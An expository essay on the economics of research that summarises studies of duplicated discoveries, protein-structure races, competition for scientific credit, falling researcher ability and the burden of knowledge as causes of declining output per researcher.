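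Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. The air force could build one prototype, drop it if it proved poor, and build the next, up to three in total. The expected cost then falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. On these figures, building one at a time beats building three at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $540,000.

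In Scherer's calculations, more parallel attempts are worth paying for when the benefits of success are larger. Uncertainty also favours more attempts, as long as the benefits are large enough to justify the search. In one example, each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If all the work must happen in one year, the most profitable plan is to make 108 attempts, which together have a 66% chance of success. Over two years, the most profitable plan allows for up to 174 attempts, with an 83% chance of success. It is substantially more profitable than the one-year plan because an early success makes the second year's attempts unnecessary. Spreading the work over three or four years adds little. These figures assume that researchers learn nothing from failed attempts. If they do learn, the case for working in stages is stronger.

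The atomic bomb project shows why a funder might not want to back only the method that looks best. In December 1941, American officials thought that centrifuges were one of the two best ways to produce material for a bomb. They backed five methods, expecting each to cost about $100 million. The centrifuges proved unworkable, and officials cancelled the plant in November 1942, but the other four methods reached production.

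Repeating a successful study can also be worthwhile if the result is doubtful. Suppose that one in ten hypotheses is true, and that an experiment supports a true hypothesis 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. After one positive result, a hypothesis has a 64% chance of being true. A second, independent positive result raises this to 97%, and a third raises it to 99.8%. The first replication may well be more useful than another new and equally doubtful finding, but the second adds very little. If the original team and the replicators share a faulty instrument or a mistaken method of analysis, even the first replication may add almost nothing.

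### How often researchers make the same discovery

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. According to the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, critics ridiculed the list as imprecise about what counts as the same idea. Clancy instead objects that such a list can show that independent discovery happens but not how often, since nobody counted the discoveries that only one person made.

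In 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. A career contains many projects, though, and only 1.2% said that it had already happened to their current one. Clancy reasons that if respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the risk over a whole project would be about 2.5%. This estimate leaves out projects that researchers had already abandoned after a rival published.

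The best data come from structural biology. Researchers who work out a protein's structure must usually deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before publishing a paper about it. The archive keeps the deposit confidential until its release, typically two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which two teams had deposited the same or very similar structures before either was released, so neither team could have copied the other's deposit.

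They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all 67,297 projects. Each race had a winner, so about 2.5% of all projects lost one. In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein a week before a team at Leiden University did. The Leiden team reported that the two structures were essentially identical, so its project duplicated the first but also confirmed it.

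This method counts unpublished projects only if the team finished before a rival's release. Among the projects whose experiments Hill and Stein could date, however, 1,778 lost before deposit and 979 after it. If the same ratio held throughout the archive, losing projects would make up about 7% of the total. That estimate still leaves out teams that gave up without depositing anything.

Not all of the early losers' work was wasted. Those who carried on after a rival's release took 1.4 years longer to deposit their work than teams that lost after depositing. They added more structures and wrote more about how the protein functions than about its shape. They were also more likely to use an existing structure as a template, which suggests that the winner's result helped them.

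In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter and colleagues studied a field that applies ideas about evolution to health and disease. They searched papers from 2007 to 2011 for technical terms that were new to the field and appeared again in a later year. Of 3,488 such terms, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible, because the count includes cases where one author used a new term in two papers. Two groups that use the same new term have not necessarily made the same discovery. They may also have had a common source, since Painter and colleagues attribute simultaneous innovations to collective behaviour.

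Bikard, a professor of strategy, looked instead at how later scientists cite earlier work. If they often cite the same two papers side by side in the same brackets, the two papers probably report the same finding. *Idea Twins* (2020) describes an algorithm that uses this pattern to find simultaneous discoveries. It identified 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Many of the paired papers had appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal.

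The method counts two papers as a simultaneous discovery only if each has at least five citations and at least three later papers cite them together in text that the algorithm can read. Simultaneous discovery may therefore be less rare than the number of pairs found among PubMed's 29.3 million papers suggests. Clancy doesn't know how many papers meet the conditions, but if one in a hundred did, there would be nearly four pairs for every hundred eligible papers. Hill and Stein point out that the method also misses abandoned projects and cases in which one paper received nearly all the citations.

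Patents suggest a much lower rate. Until 2013, if two parties claimed the same invention, the American patent office held a proceeding to decide who had invented it first. It issued 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, or about 0.02% of the successful applications from a comparable period. The count leaves out inventors who dropped a project or never applied because they had found a rival's patent.

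Despite the gaps, these figures make it difficult to blame duplication for severe crowding. In the random-choice model, a crowding exponent (λ) of 0.75, which MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, requires about 55 researchers for every 100 problems and makes about 23% of projects redundant. If 2.5% of projects are redundant, λ is about 0.97, and if 7% are, it is about 0.93. Either λ is usually closer to 1 than to 0.75, or something other than finished duplicate projects causes most of the crowding. Abandoned projects and partly overlapping work could account for some of the difference, but nobody has counted them.

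The rate of duplication also varies widely between problems. Hill and Stein found that papers from races received about 26 citations in five years, compared with about 17 for other papers, so duplication was more common on proteins that attracted more interest. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing a given result is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. For an important result with a 10% chance each year, that falls to 12%. Other researchers would therefore publish many of the most important results within 20 years, even though most papers would have no replacement in that time.

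Clancy's calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. Long periods of isolation provide a rough check on this assumption. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides lost much of their access to each other's journals, and the titles of their papers became less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

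### Why later researchers should repeat less

Researchers duplicate less work when they work one after another, because those who arrive after a result is public can read it and choose another problem. In the earlier example of a field with 100 equal problems, 100 researchers working for one year solve about 63. If ten work each year for ten years, and each group picks only from the problems still open, they solve about 90, because only researchers working in the same year can duplicate each other's work. If no group could learn what earlier groups had done, they would also solve only about 63 over the ten years.

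Researchers have good reason to look for existing work, because they get little credit for a result that is already public. But finished work can take a long time to become public. Structural biologists are especially secretive, since a rival can easily imitate a result that was expensive to produce. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% said they rarely or never circulated a paper before a journal published it.

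Faster publication prevented some conflicts between patent applications. The American patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which could take years. It later began publishing most of them after 18 months. According to a study by Sonja Lück and colleagues, which Clancy reviews, the change reduced the number of new applications that conflicted with pending ones by 5–15%. Most conflicts continued, so the delay was not their main cause. Some inventors may have missed earlier applications because patent records are hard to search. Others may have known about the earlier invention and tried to patent a variation that turned out to be too similar.

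A failed attempt is even harder to learn about. Journals often reject papers that report no positive finding, so a later researcher may see an open problem and try an approach that several people have already found useless. The Protein Data Bank avoids part of this problem by releasing every deposit after a year, even if no paper appears, as happened with about a quarter of the projects outside races. Most fields have no such archive, and even this one leaves out projects that never produced a structure.

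### Single-cell analysis methods

Access to earlier work doesn't always prevent repetition. *The duplication crisis* (Taylor-King, 2024) gives an example from the analysis of single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. A website that tracks software for this analysis lists more than 1,800 tools. Many of them perform imputation, which means they estimate the readings for genes that the equipment missed in some cells but detected in similar ones.

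According to Taylor-King, there are hundreds and perhaps thousands of papers on imputation methods. Each new method usually comes with its own paper and code, and a brief comparison with some other methods. Other researchers then write reviews that compare the methods more thoroughly, and have to update the reviews when more methods appear. People rarely improve or combine the existing tools. Many analysts now skip imputation, partly because a statistical model can allow for missing readings without filling them in.

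The formula for parallel attempts at an uncertain problem is a weak defence of these methods, because it assumes that people can recognise a success, and here they often can't. If the equipment recorded nothing, no one can check whether the gene was inactive or the measurement failed. Reviewers can at best say that one method tends to work better than another in certain conditions, so even after a hundred attempts there may be no agreed solution that would let everyone stop.

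The number of tools overstates the waste, because the tools serve many different purposes and some of the variety is useful. But surveys of scientists who lost a race and searches for pairs of matching discoveries would miss most of this duplication, because the developers of the later tools could read the earlier papers and produced something slightly different, rather than independently reaching the same result at the same time.

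Taylor-King attributes this duplication to scientists getting credit for publishing a new method but not for improving someone else's. He contrasts PyTorch, a machine-learning library that came out of industry and has gained more and more contributors, with academic tools in biology, which often stop working after a key researcher leaves the laboratory. He admits that he has no hard numbers for this explanation. If he is right, better access to past work would do little to reduce this kind of duplication, and journals would need to let new authors update an existing paper and get credit for it.

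## Does competition for credit lower what a field produces?

The credit researchers get for a result can differ greatly from what their work adds to the field. Suppose a field has three open problems, worth 60, 30 and 10, and anyone who works on one is sure to solve it. The credit for each problem equals its value, and everyone who worked on it gets an equal share.

If six researchers each want as much credit as possible, four will settle on the first problem, two on the second and none on the third. Each gets 15 in credit, and nobody can do better by moving, since the third problem is worth only 10. The field gets 90, while three coordinated researchers, one on each problem, would produce 100.

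A seventh researcher does best by joining the first problem, where each person's share is then 60/5 = 12. The field still gets 90, so the newcomer's marginal return to the field is zero. The newcomer's 12 comes from the four people already working on the problem, whose shares fall from 15 to 12.

| Researchers | On the 60 | On the 30 | On the 10 | Credit of the last to join | Value to the field |
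|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 90 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 90 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Competition causes only part of this. Three people are enough to solve every problem in this field, so a fourth would add nothing even with perfect coordination. The loss from competition is the 10 from the third problem, plus anything the surplus researchers could have achieved in another field.

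### Crowding into the best problems

Extra researchers are more useful when success is uncertain, but they can still choose the wrong problem. Suppose there are two problems, worth 60 and 40, and each attempt at either has an independent 50% chance of success. If two researchers take one problem each, the expected total value is 30 + 20 = 50. If both take the first problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, so the expected total value is only 45. But each researcher's expected credit is half of that, 22.5, which is more than the 20 available from the second problem, so both choose the first.

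*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models this rush into the most rewarding areas with a fixed number of researchers and many problems. If m researchers work on a problem worth z and solve it with probability P(m), each can expect z · P(m)/m. Researchers move between problems until this average return is the same on every problem that anyone works on. The field would gain most if they instead equalised the marginal return, z · P′(m), where P′(m) is the increase in the chance of success from one more researcher.

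Crowding does not always cause a misallocation. If P(m) were proportional to m^λ, with the same λ for every problem, the marginal return would be the same fraction of the average return on every problem. Researchers who equalised average returns across problems would then also equalise marginal returns, which is the best allocation. But a probability can't exceed 1, so as a problem becomes very crowded, the marginal return must eventually become a smaller fraction of the average.

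In the standard model of a patent race, each researcher has the same chance of a breakthrough at every moment, and a later discovery is worth less than an earlier one. Suppose 13 researchers divide themselves between a problem worth 4 and one worth 16, and m researchers working on a problem obtain, on average, a fraction m/(1 + m) of its value. When they compete, 2 work on the lesser problem and 11 on the greater, while the best division is 4 and 9. Competition lowers the total value the field can expect only slightly, from 17.6 to 17.3. With many problems of very unequal value, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation would produce up to about 20% more than competition does.

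The losses may be larger when researchers can move on to new problems. A planner would be less hurried about the best problems, because they can be solved later. But a researcher who leaves a good problem alone mostly leaves it for rivals to solve. Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with two researchers, two periods, and problems worth 3 and 1. One researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem in a period, and two together have a 1/2 chance. The field can expect about 2.55 over the two periods if they start on different problems, compared with 2.50 if both start on the better one. But if one starts on the better problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and 0.90 from taking the lesser problem.

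When somebody wins a race, the losers must also spend effort moving to another problem. By Hopenhayn and Squintani's rough calculations, these effects over time can be orders of magnitude larger than the misallocation at a single moment. Competition can also speed up depletion by leading people to solve the best problems too soon, which leaves later researchers with a worse set to choose from.

An easy problem may earn a researcher more credit per year of work than a more valuable one. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, similarly find that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects. They argue that patents and prizes may fail to correct this, because the right reward for an invention depends on what else the inventor could have discovered.

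Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that Bryan and Lemus assume no duplicated effort and no cost of switching projects. Under those assumptions, the best plan is to put everyone on the most valuable problem, solve it, and move to the next, so crowding is not necessarily wasteful. Hopenhayn and Squintani's own result requires that each extra researcher on a problem helps less than the one before. It also assumes that credit matches the value of a solution and that nobody owns an open problem. A patent would not help, because it gives ownership only after someone has found the solution. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising the less rewarding areas, for example through research grants.

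### Teams that choose the same method

Competitors may also choose methods that are too similar. Suppose two teams want to solve the same problem. The standard method has a 50% chance of working, and an unusual method has an independent 30% chance. Every team that uses a working method finds the answer, but only the first gets credit. If both succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

If both teams use the standard method, each has a 25% chance of getting the credit. A team that switches to the unusual method lowers its own chance to 22.5%, so neither switches. Yet if one team did switch, the chance that someone solves the problem would rise from 50% to 65%, and the rival's chance of getting the credit would rise from 25% to 42.5%.

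Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, two teams choose from a range of projects, and the more similar their projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and in the main version of the model, the team that produces it receives its full value. A team that chooses a project less like its rival's makes it more likely that one will succeed when the other fails, but it ignores the rival's share of this benefit. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that academics work on projects that are far too similar, though they accept that parallel attempts and independent confirmation can be worthwhile.

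Their model also shows that competitors may take too many risks. Suppose a rival's result will have a quality anywhere between 4 and 5, and a researcher can choose a project with the same range or one that ranges from 3 to 6. The wider range raises the expected quality of the better result from 4.67 to 4.89. It raises the researcher's own expected reward by 0.28, partly by reducing the rival's. If the risky project cost an extra 0.25, the researcher would still choose it, even though the cost would exceed society's gain of 0.22. Dasgupta and Maskin find that competitors also tend to spend too much on trying to win, but they leave open whether competition leads to too much research overall.

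### How competition can spread researchers out

Competition for credit can also send people to problems they would otherwise neglect. In the field with problems worth 60, 30 and 10, two of the six researchers choose the second problem only because they would have to share the credit for the first. If everyone who solved a problem got full credit for it, however many others solved it, all six would choose the first problem, and the field would get 60 instead of 90.

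The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who want credit may divide themselves among rival methods better than scientists who all choose the method that looks most likely to work. Michael Strevens, another philosopher, makes a related argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) about the priority rule, which gives the credit to whoever is first, however close the others were. He sees the rule as a way of dividing resources among research programmes and argues that it works especially well when a second success adds little for society.

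The example of the two teams shows how this can happen. Suppose the unusual method has a 40% chance of working instead of 30%. If every team that found the answer got full credit, both would use the standard method, and the chance of solving the problem would be 50%. If only the first team gets credit, switching to the unusual method raises a team's chance of credit from 25% to 30%. One team therefore switches, and the chance of solving the problem rises to 70%.

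In this example, under the priority rule, one team switches whenever the unusual method has more than a one-in-three chance of working. If the chance is lower, both teams stay with the standard method, although the field would still gain if one switched. The case for the priority rule is therefore compatible with Dasgupta and Maskin's result. Rewarding only the first team to succeed can produce more variety than rewarding every success, but still less than would be best for the field.

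The argument still holds if the winner doesn't take everything. If two successful teams split one prize equally, each team's expected credit is the same as when chance decides which is first. The teams spread out because a second solution adds nothing to the total credit. This assumes that researchers know roughly how promising each method is and how many others are using it, which may not be true in a secretive field.

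### Small steps on existing work

Scientists can neglect new lines of research even when nobody duplicates anyone else's work. *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) models scientists who choose projects one after another. Each knows how valuable the earlier projects were, then picks the project with the highest expected value. They tend to choose slight variations on existing work, even when a new line of research would produce more in the long run.

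A simplified example shows why. Suppose another variation on existing work is always worth 2. The first project in a new line is equally likely to be worth 3 or nothing, so it is worth 1.5 on average. If it succeeds, every later project in that line is also worth 3. Ten scientists who only produce variations add 20 in total. If the first scientist tries the new line instead, and the other nine follow whichever line has proved better, the expected total is 24. But the first scientist would give up 0.5 on average for the benefit of the others, so nobody tries it.

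In Mandler's model, new lines of research have a further advantage because they can branch in several directions, so scientists can switch to another branch if one fails. Rewarding citations may encourage scientists to start new lines, since those who follow will cite them. However, a new line must succeed before it attracts citations, so the incentive may be too weak. In other cases, the incentive can lead scientists to start too many new lines.

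Mandler also finds that less communication can help, because scientists who don't know what others are doing may have to try something new. By the late 1960s, much of particle physics had abandoned quantum field theory for an approach called the bootstrap model. A relatively isolated group in the Soviet Union kept working on gauge fields, which later became the basis of the standard model. This is only one case, and isolated groups that spend years on a bad idea rarely become famous. But it suggests that announcing projects early to prevent duplication may lead researchers to agree too soon about which work is promising.

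### Rushed work in structural biology

Competition may also affect how carefully researchers work. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, scientists decide how long to work on a project before publishing. More time improves the result but increases the risk that a rival will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them the most.

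Structural biology is a good field for testing this because the quality of a protein structure can be measured objectively. In a sample of 20,434 newly solved structures, Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality: the level of detail in the X-ray data, how well the structure fits data the scientists had set aside for checking, and how many of its angles are physically implausible. To estimate how promising each project was, they predicted its citations from facts available beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

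Among laboratories that compete for publications, projects at the 90th percentile of promise were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, compared with a base rate of about 6%. Teams finished the more promising projects about two and a half months sooner, when less promising ones typically took 1.8 years. These times start after scientists had collected their X-ray data, so they leave out the often slow work of growing protein crystals. The more promising structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

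Larger structures tend to have lower quality, but accounting for size reduced the estimated effect by only about 10%. This suggests that the effect doesn't arise simply because promising proteins are harder to solve. Careless scientists choosing popular proteins can't explain all of it either, because a smaller but still substantial gap remained between projects led by the same scientist.

Hill and Stein's most useful comparison is between structural-genomics groups and other laboratories. The structural-genomics groups are publicly funded and try to cover as wide a variety of proteins as possible. They publish papers about only a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for the other laboratories, so they have less reason to care about being first. On the least promising proteins, the two kinds of team produced work of similar quality. Quality fell for both as the proteins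 became more promising, but it fell by about 0.4 standard deviations more in the other laboratories.

This difference is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. They consider it conservative, because the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first. A survey experiment supports their explanation. Researchers from several fields were likely to plan faster work and fewer quality checks when they read a scenario with strong competition.

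Lower quality matters only for some purposes. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to bind to it requires more detail. By one proposed standard, about 35% of the structures from competing laboratories had X-ray data that were too coarse for drug design.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually needed an entirely new experiment. Assuming a cost of $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion improving rushed work since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, enough for about 19,000 to 55,000 repeated experiments. Other assumptions about the cost of each experiment widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. They use the structural-genomics groups to represent how scientists would behave without a race, which is imperfect because those groups mostly study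 simpler and less popular proteins.

Researchers race each other to solve a protein's structure, but the extra work comes later, when another team has to return to a protein whose structure is already in the archive. Counts of independent discoveries leave out this work. It lowers output per researcher in later years, even though the remaining proteins may be no harder to solve.

### What the loser of a race gives up

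In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured how much credit scientists lose by coming second. They compared pairs of teams that had each finished the same structure before either result became public. The winner was hard to predict from the teams' experience or prestige, so the difference in their later success mostly reflects the reward for being first.

The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, which left them with 44% of each pair's total. Losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, but nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The choice of journal explains most of the citation gap, which shrinks to 4% once Hill and Stein control for journal.

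Losing also affected careers. Five years later, scientists on losing teams were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures, and their later work received 20% fewer citations. For novices, the drop in citations was 34%.

Reputation can matter more than being first. When a well-known laboratory raced a little-known one, it received 65% of the pair's citations if it was first and 54% if it was second.

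These figures suggest that winner-take-all models overstate the incentive to race, at least for teams that have already finished their work. Teams beaten before they finish may suffer more, since top journals rarely accept a paper submitted after a rival has published. But scientists decide how hard to race based on what they expect to lose, and the 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected far worse outcomes than the data showed.

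| | Scientists' average estimate | Measured in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that the loser still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

If losers received 59% fewer citations than winners, they would have 29% of each pair's total instead of the actual 44%. Hill and Stein suggest that better information might make scientists less worried about losing. It might also reduce the rush, even if journals didn't change how they allocate credit.

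### When speed is worth the cost

A team that loses a race misses out on credit, but the field still gets the result. The field produces less only if the team would otherwise have solved another problem, tried a different method or worked more carefully. The evidence that competition lowers quality is fairly strong in structural biology, but the evidence that it draws researchers away from other worthwhile problems is weaker, since the estimate of up to 20% comes from a model.

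Getting a result sooner can be worth a loss of quality. Hill and Stein note that the structure of the spike protein of the virus that causes Covid-19 was a key input to vaccine development. Holding it back for two months to improve its detail might have delayed vaccines that people urgently needed. But a rushed structure that is too coarse for drug design can delay a treatment until someone repeats the experiment. Races are most common for the proteins that other scientists most want to use, so both mistakes and delays in this work are especially harmful.

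Results can come out quickly without competition. The structural-genomics groups deposited their structures an average of about 0.6 years after collecting the data, compared with 1.7 years for other laboratories. Their structures were somewhat simpler, but the groups also rarely wrote papers to accompany them. Competing laboratories usually kept their data private until they had a manuscript ready. Credit for being first therefore gives scientists a reason both to finish the paper quickly and to withhold the data until it is ready.

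## What else makes later researchers less productive, or more?

Counts of duplicated projects suggest mild crowding, with an exponent (λ) of about 0.93 or higher. Other evidence points to more severe crowding. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research productivity, cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which pooled earlier studies and found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. Abandoned projects and races may explain part of the difference. But output per researcher can also fall without duplication or competition to finish first, and some effects of growth raise it.

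### Less able recruits

Suppose a population consists of four equal groups, whose members would produce 10, 8, 6 and 4 results a year as researchers. At first, only the most able group goes to university, and half of its graduates become researchers. Later, everyone goes to university, and a random quarter of graduates become researchers. The number of researchers has doubled, but their average output has fallen from 10 to 7, even though the problems are no harder and researchers don't hinder each other.

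Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that something similar happened in the United States. They define researchers as scientists and engineers whose main activity is research or development. Between 1960 and 2017, the number of researchers rose about sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. But the share of college graduates who were researchers fell, so the growth came from the expansion of higher education, not from a greater preference for research among graduates.

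No direct record shows how able researchers were in 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. In their model, people earn the going rate in their line of work multiplied by how much they can do. People choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research, depending on what suits them best. When research expands, it draws in people who would have done something else if the rewards had been slightly lower. If these people are less able than the average researcher, average ability falls.

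Two facts about pay suggest that later researchers are less able. Researchers' pay became more unequal as their numbers grew, as one would expect if weaker recruits joined strong ones. Researchers who left for other work also earned less than those who stayed, by about 5% in the revised version of the paper, after adjusting for gender, race and ethnicity. Those who left were probably close to the margin already, so their pay is a rough guide to marginal researchers' ability.

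The 2024 draft estimates that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the period to 2021 and estimate a fall of 52.6%. Nearly all of this fall comes from the expansion of higher education. In the 2024 draft, the way graduates sorted between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised the average, because a smaller share of them went into research.

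This changes what the history of economic growth implies about depletion. Economists often measure knowledge by total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Its growth rate stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose sixfold. If every researcher counts equally, the knowledge exponent (φ) in the 2024 draft is −0.8, which means each researcher adds less new knowledge as the stock grows. But if average ability halved, the effective number of researchers rose only about threefold. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that this correction makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high. Since that rate is proportional to 1/(1 − φ), the corrected φ would be about 0. A researcher of a given ability would then add about as much new knowledge as in 1960, although it would be a smaller percentage of the total.

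The draft assumes that λ is 1, meaning there is no crowding. If there was crowding, it would explain some of the remaining decline, and φ would be higher still.

In the current abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu conclude that the decline in productivity, adjusted for ability, is half of what earlier work found. With the draft's figures, productivity fell by a factor of about three instead of six. Ekerdt and Wu treat selection as separate from λ, which measures crowding, and the draft does not divide λ into parts, so the result does not show that selection explains half of the crowding. A study that counts researchers without adjusting for ability while a field is expanding could mistake falling ability for crowding, but the size of the error would depend on how fast the share of people in research was rising.

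They call the decline transitional because it depends on the share of people who do research, whereas crowding depends on the number of researchers. If the population doubles and the share stays the same, there are twice as many people at every level of ability, so the average researcher is as able as before. A λ below 1 would still lower output per researcher, because there would be more researchers. When the share stops rising, average ability stops falling, but it stays at the lower level.

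The estimate depends heavily on how much pay inequality among researchers has risen. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that a 1% change in the measured rise would change the estimated decline by about 0.8%, while a 1% change in the pay gap between leavers and stayers would change it by less than 0.1%. This is a weakness because pay can become more unequal for other reasons. For example, if employers started paying more for the same differences in ability, the method would exaggerate the decline. Ekerdt and Wu address one alternative explanation, that older researchers increasingly profit from past inventions, by showing that the trends were similar among researchers under 35.

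Other evidence supports the direction of the change, though not its size. Young Americans who became scientists or engineers had lower and more varied aptitude scores in a survey that began in 1997 than in one that began in 1979, while the scores of other workers did not shift this way. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, in which the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially when the government expanded doctoral programmes. American inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. But Ekerdt and Wu warn that the later inventors may have been less experienced or had more to learn.

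If selection is the only cause, average productivity falls only because the additional recruits are less able, and the most able researchers should be as productive as ever. Depletion would make the most able researchers' work harder too.

### More to learn before starting

The economist Benjamin Jones calls the growing amount that researchers have to learn the *burden of knowledge*. According to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), Jones's influential 2009 paper on the subject attributes the fall in research productivity to the success of past research. The lengthening walk in Astral Codex Ten's foraging analogy represents the same burden.

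Researchers can respond by training for longer. Someone who works from age 22 to 62 and trains for the first six years has 34 years left for research. If training takes ten years, 30 are left, and lifetime output falls by about 12% even if the problems are no harder.

Later researchers can also learn a smaller part of the field. This doesn't make them less productive on projects within their speciality, but other projects now need a team. Output per person stays the same if two specialists can divide a one-year project and finish in six months, but it halves if both need the full year because each has to follow the other's work.

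Jones found signs of both responses in American patents. Each decade, the age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years, and the average team grew by about 17%. Inventors also became less likely to move to a different field between patents. Teams may have grown partly because equipment became more expensive, but this would not explain why inventors switched fields less often.

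Specialisation also makes output depend on who works with whom. *The Simple Economics of Discovery* (Banchio and Carnehl, 2026) models researchers who divide their effort between exploring new ideas and mastering technical methods. In the model, researchers specialise according to comparative advantage, but the superstar teams that form are not best for society.

The burden of knowledge doesn't have to grow with every discovery. A general theory can replace a long list of facts, and software can carry out a calculation that researchers once spent months learning to do by hand. Better textbooks would therefore raise output if this burden is the cause, but they would do much less if the remaining problems are harder. The burden should also be light in a new field, even if many people work in it, because there is little to learn.

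### Keeping up with colleagues

Training covers past discoveries, but researchers also have to keep up with what their colleagues are discovering now. Bill Nunn and colleagues model this in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*. In their model, knowledge consists of steps along a single line, and each of N researchers acts at random moments, once per unit of time on average. In the version with full information, a researcher at the frontier takes a new step, and one who is behind uses the action to catch up. No step is harder than the last, and every new step advances the frontier.

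Whoever takes a new step is briefly alone at the frontier, with the other N − 1 researchers behind. The chance that the next action anywhere in the community is another new step is therefore only 1/N. If it isn't, somebody has caught up. There are then two people at the frontier and the chance is 2/N, then 3/N, and so on. The probability that n actions in a row pass without a new step is

(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − n/N) ≈ e^(−n²/2N).

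This probability falls substantially once n reaches about √N. Adding it up over all values of n, starting from 0, gives the average number of actions per new step, which is about √(πN/2). The community performs N actions per unit of time, so the frontier moves at a speed of about

N / √(πN/2) = √(2N/π).

A community of 100 researchers takes about 8 new steps per unit of time, and one of 400 takes about 16. Four times as many researchers are only twice as fast, because each new step leaves everyone else behind and they have to catch up before they can contribute again. In the smaller community, 8% of all actions advance the frontier, and in the larger one 4% do. (The formula for this share in the paper is too high by a factor of √2, given the speed it derives.)

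In the knowledge production function, this model corresponds to λ = 0.5 and φ = 0, so it produces strong crowding without duplication, competition or depletion. But it assumes that catching up takes as long as discovering something. If catching up took a hundredth as long, a field of ten researchers would lose less than a tenth of its output. The square-root pattern would reappear only in a much larger field, perhaps of a thousand researchers or more.

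Nunn and colleagues also consider researchers who can't tell who is ahead. These researchers spend a fixed share of their time trying to take new steps and the rest learning from randomly chosen colleagues, who may know less than they do. If they spend the best share of their time (about 72%) on new steps, the paper's formula gives a limit of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 steps per unit of time, however large the community becomes. A lone researcher who spent all their time trying to take new steps would average 1, so even an unlimited number of colleagues would speed progress up by only 44%. Duplication is part of the reason, because people who don't know where the frontier is often take steps that others have already taken.

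If keeping up is the main cause of crowding, researchers in large fields should spend more of their time reading than those in small fields of the same age. The burden-of-knowledge explanation instead predicts that reading time differs between old and young fields.

### Papers that nobody notices

In a large field, a good result may also go unnoticed. Suppose everyone reads 200 new papers a year and writes two. In a field of 500 people, the 1,000 new papers average 100 readers each, a fifth of the field. In a field of 50,000, the 100,000 new papers still average 100 readers each, but that is only 0.2% of the field. Two researchers who meet are then unlikely to have read the same new paper, although they probably both know the classics.

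In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), the sociologists Johan Chu and James Evans argue that when too many papers appear, readers and reviewers lack the time to understand unfamiliar ideas, so they relate new work to what they already know. They also argue that promising ideas compete for attention, and none may get enough to become established.

Their data cover 90 million papers in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations among them. In years when a subject published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already well cited, and the list of the most-cited papers changed less. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 11.9% when it published about 50,000. New papers in large fields were less likely to become highly cited. Those that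 did tended to do so quickly, without gradually gaining attention as was common in smaller fields.

New papers in large fields were also less disruptive. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* explains that a paper counts as disruptive if later papers that cite it seldom cite the work it builds on, which suggests that it made that work redundant. Large fields are often old, so depletion could produce similar results. However, according to Nunn and colleagues, Chu and Evans found slower progress per person in larger fields even when the fields were equally mature.

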